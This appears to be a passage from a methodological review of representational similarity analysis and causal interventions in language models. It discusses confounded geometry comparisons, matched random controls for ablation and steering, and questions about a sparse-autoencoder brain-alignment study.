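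In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed cases in which systems that rely on completely different features have similar geometries. In their simplest case, two systems receive the same points on a plane. In one system, the similarity of two points depends on the distance between them, and in the other it depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin. For a set of birds and bicycles, points that were close together were also at similar angles, so the two geometries correlated strongly. For dogs and aeroplanes from the same population, distance and angle were no longer closely related, so the correlation was low even though the systems had not changed.

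Dujmović and colleagues trained one VGG-16 image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained others on the same photographs with a single coloured pixel added, whose position indicated the category. These networks learned to use only the pixel. They classified perfectly when it was present and performed near chance when it was missing.

For one of the networks, the team had placed the pixels so that the distances between them matched the ordinary network's dissimilarities between categories. On images with pixels, this network was almost as similar to the ordinary one as two ordinary networks were to each other. Networks whose pixel positions did not match the ordinary network's geometry were much less similar to it. The same method worked with recordings from macaque visual cortex. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched the recordings as well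 as a network that had learned from natural images.

Dujmović and colleagues ran a further experiment to address the objection that such carefully placed pixels would not occur in practice. They chose the positions by category, without using any measured geometry. They put the pixels for animate things near one another and away from those for inanimate things, and within the animate group they put faces near faces and bodies near bodies. The resulting network correlated with human brain data as well as one trained on natural images. Random positions gave a significantly lower correlation.

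Most word lists contain a hierarchy of categories. Birds, for example, differ from furniture in frequency, spelling, meaning and the verbs that accompany them. If a list mixes categories, a score that follows any one of these differences will partly reproduce the pattern of human similarity judgments. Comparing items within a category, such as birds, removes this source of agreement, but not the sources that operate within the category.

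*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reached a similar result without deliberately introducing a confound. It trained many small networks to output two features, one harder than the other. Networks that had learned the same pair of features should have been the most similar, but the RSA results distorted this pattern considerably because the features did not influence the representations equally.

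Representations that serve the same function equally well can also have different similarity matrices. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show that this can happen when a network's inputs have symmetries. The network can even drift from one matrix to another as training continues.

Dujmović and colleagues write that their results are not an indictment of RSA itself, and that they can't tell whether confounds like theirs are behind published findings. Showing that they are would require finding the confounds.

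Defenders of geometric comparisons can reply that a representation is nothing more than a pattern of similarities, so two systems with the same pattern represent the world alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the pattern depends on which items the researcher chooses, as the example of the birds and dogs shows. They add that this definition leaves out what many psychologists want to know, such as whether a visual system recognises objects by their shape or their surface. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, agrees that RSA leaves open whether a network works by the same mechanism as the brain.

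*Statistical inference on representational geometries* makes a more modest claim for geometry, that the distances among all items, suitably measured, capture what information any linear readout could extract. The pixel networks don't refute this claim, because their vectors did allow a linear readout to separate the categories in those images. But it would be a mistake to infer that the information came from the same features.

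A very close match may also be better evidence than a moderate one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) measured how often pairs of representations with a given similarity also performed about equally well on a task. Nearly all pairs did as similarity approached 1, but so did many pairs with low similarity. The paper's measure isn't a rank correlation, and even if the result carried over, it wouldn't strengthen the evidence from a ρ of 0.20, which is far from 1.

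Researchers disagree more broadly about how to evaluate networks as models of human vision. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, a reply to a critique by Bowers and others, Golan, Taylor and colleagues argue that an ideal model should account for both behaviour and brain data, in natural conditions and in designed experiments. They also argue that networks are valuable because they make testable predictions for any input. In their response to the commentaries, Bowers et al. accept that networks will be important for modelling vision but still disagree about how to assess their similarity to people. Both positions are compatible with experiments that separate possible explanations. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* recommends such experiments, using images altered to remove confounds. A word list that separates frequency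 from typicality would serve the same purpose for language models.

### Testing whether the model uses the structure

Even if a score predicts typicality within categories, beats every baseline, and can't be explained by frequency, the model may not use typicality. A direction in the model's vectors could track typicality perfectly as a side effect of something else the model has learned, and removing that direction might not change the model's behavior.

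One option for an intervention is ablation, which removes the supposed feature. If v is a direction of length 1 and x̄ is the average hidden state, the ablated state is

x′ = x − ((x − x̄) · v) v

This gives every word the same average value along v and leaves all other directions unchanged. The other option is to add a multiple of v to the state, so that "penguin" moves towards the typical end.

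Shifting activations along a direction and ablating that direction both need a matched random change for comparison, because almost any large enough disturbance will affect a model. A random shift should have the same length as the real one. A random ablation should remove about as much variance as the real one. With 4,096 dimensions, a single random direction contains on average about 1/4,096 of the variance, so removing it may have little effect for that reason alone.

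The researcher also has to decide in advance what behaviour should change. If people are more willing to extend a new fact to all birds from robins than from penguins, a model that uses typicality in the same way should do the same. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.70 to the generalisation from robins and 0.50 to the one from penguins. If shifting "penguin" towards the typical end of the direction raises the penguin probability to 0.65, while random shifts of the same size raise it to only 0.52 on average, the direction affects this behaviour. The researcher should then also try a direction for word frequency, and check that the model still answers unrelated questions about penguins normally.

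Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, also ran an ablation with matched controls but measured a different outcome. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and sorted the latents into types such as semantic and syntactic. They then used the latents' activations to predict fMRI recordings of eight people listening to stories. At a middle layer, predictions from all the latents together correlated with brain activity at 0.304. The correlation was 0.285 for the semantic latents alone and 0.213 for a random set with the same total variance as the semantic latents.

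Guo and colleagues then replaced the semantic latents' activations with their averages. They report that the variance explained in the brain data fell by 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the same number of random latents and 0.06 for random latents with the same variance. The larger fall for the semantic latents is consistent with a special role for them, but a fall of 0.14 is puzzling because the full model explained only 0.092 of the variance. It is possible if the fall was measured in different parts of the brain, or if the predictions after ablation were worse than guessing the average. When the researchers refitted their predictions after the ablation, the correlation fell from 0.304 to 0.194, which corresponds to a fall in explained variance from about 9% to 4%.

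Whatever its exact size, the effect is a worse fit to brain recordings. This shows which latents help a regression predict brain activity, but not whether GPT-2 XL uses them to predict text. Guo and colleagues call the results only "evidence consistent with" a causal role.

They also present what they call behavioural validation, but the behaviour is that of human readers. They first predicted reading times from word frequency, word length, position in the sentence and how surprising each word was, a much more thorough set of controls than typicality studies usually have. They then added 50 components summarising the semantic latents, which raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 38.4 for self-paced reading, and by 24.7 and 31.2 for two eye-tracking measures. They report p < 0.001 for all three.

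Adding 50 useless predictors should raise the log-likelihood by about 25 on average. If each component had its own coefficient, the p-values would be about 0.009, 0.50 and 0.11. But random latents raised the log-likelihood by only 2.1, so the analysis may have had fewer free parameters than its description implies. Until the number of parameters is clear, the reading-time results only weakly support even a link with human behaviour.

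The negation experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, described in the previous section, comes closer to testing whether the model uses a representation, because it measured changes in what the model wrote. A typicality study could use the same design.

It would be hard to guess from ρ which directions affect a model's predictions. The dominant dimensions described earlier can largely determine cosine similarity but have little effect on those predictions. A model might also rely on a direction that barely affects the cosine between "penguin" and "bird" whenever it has to predict which traits penguins share with other birds.
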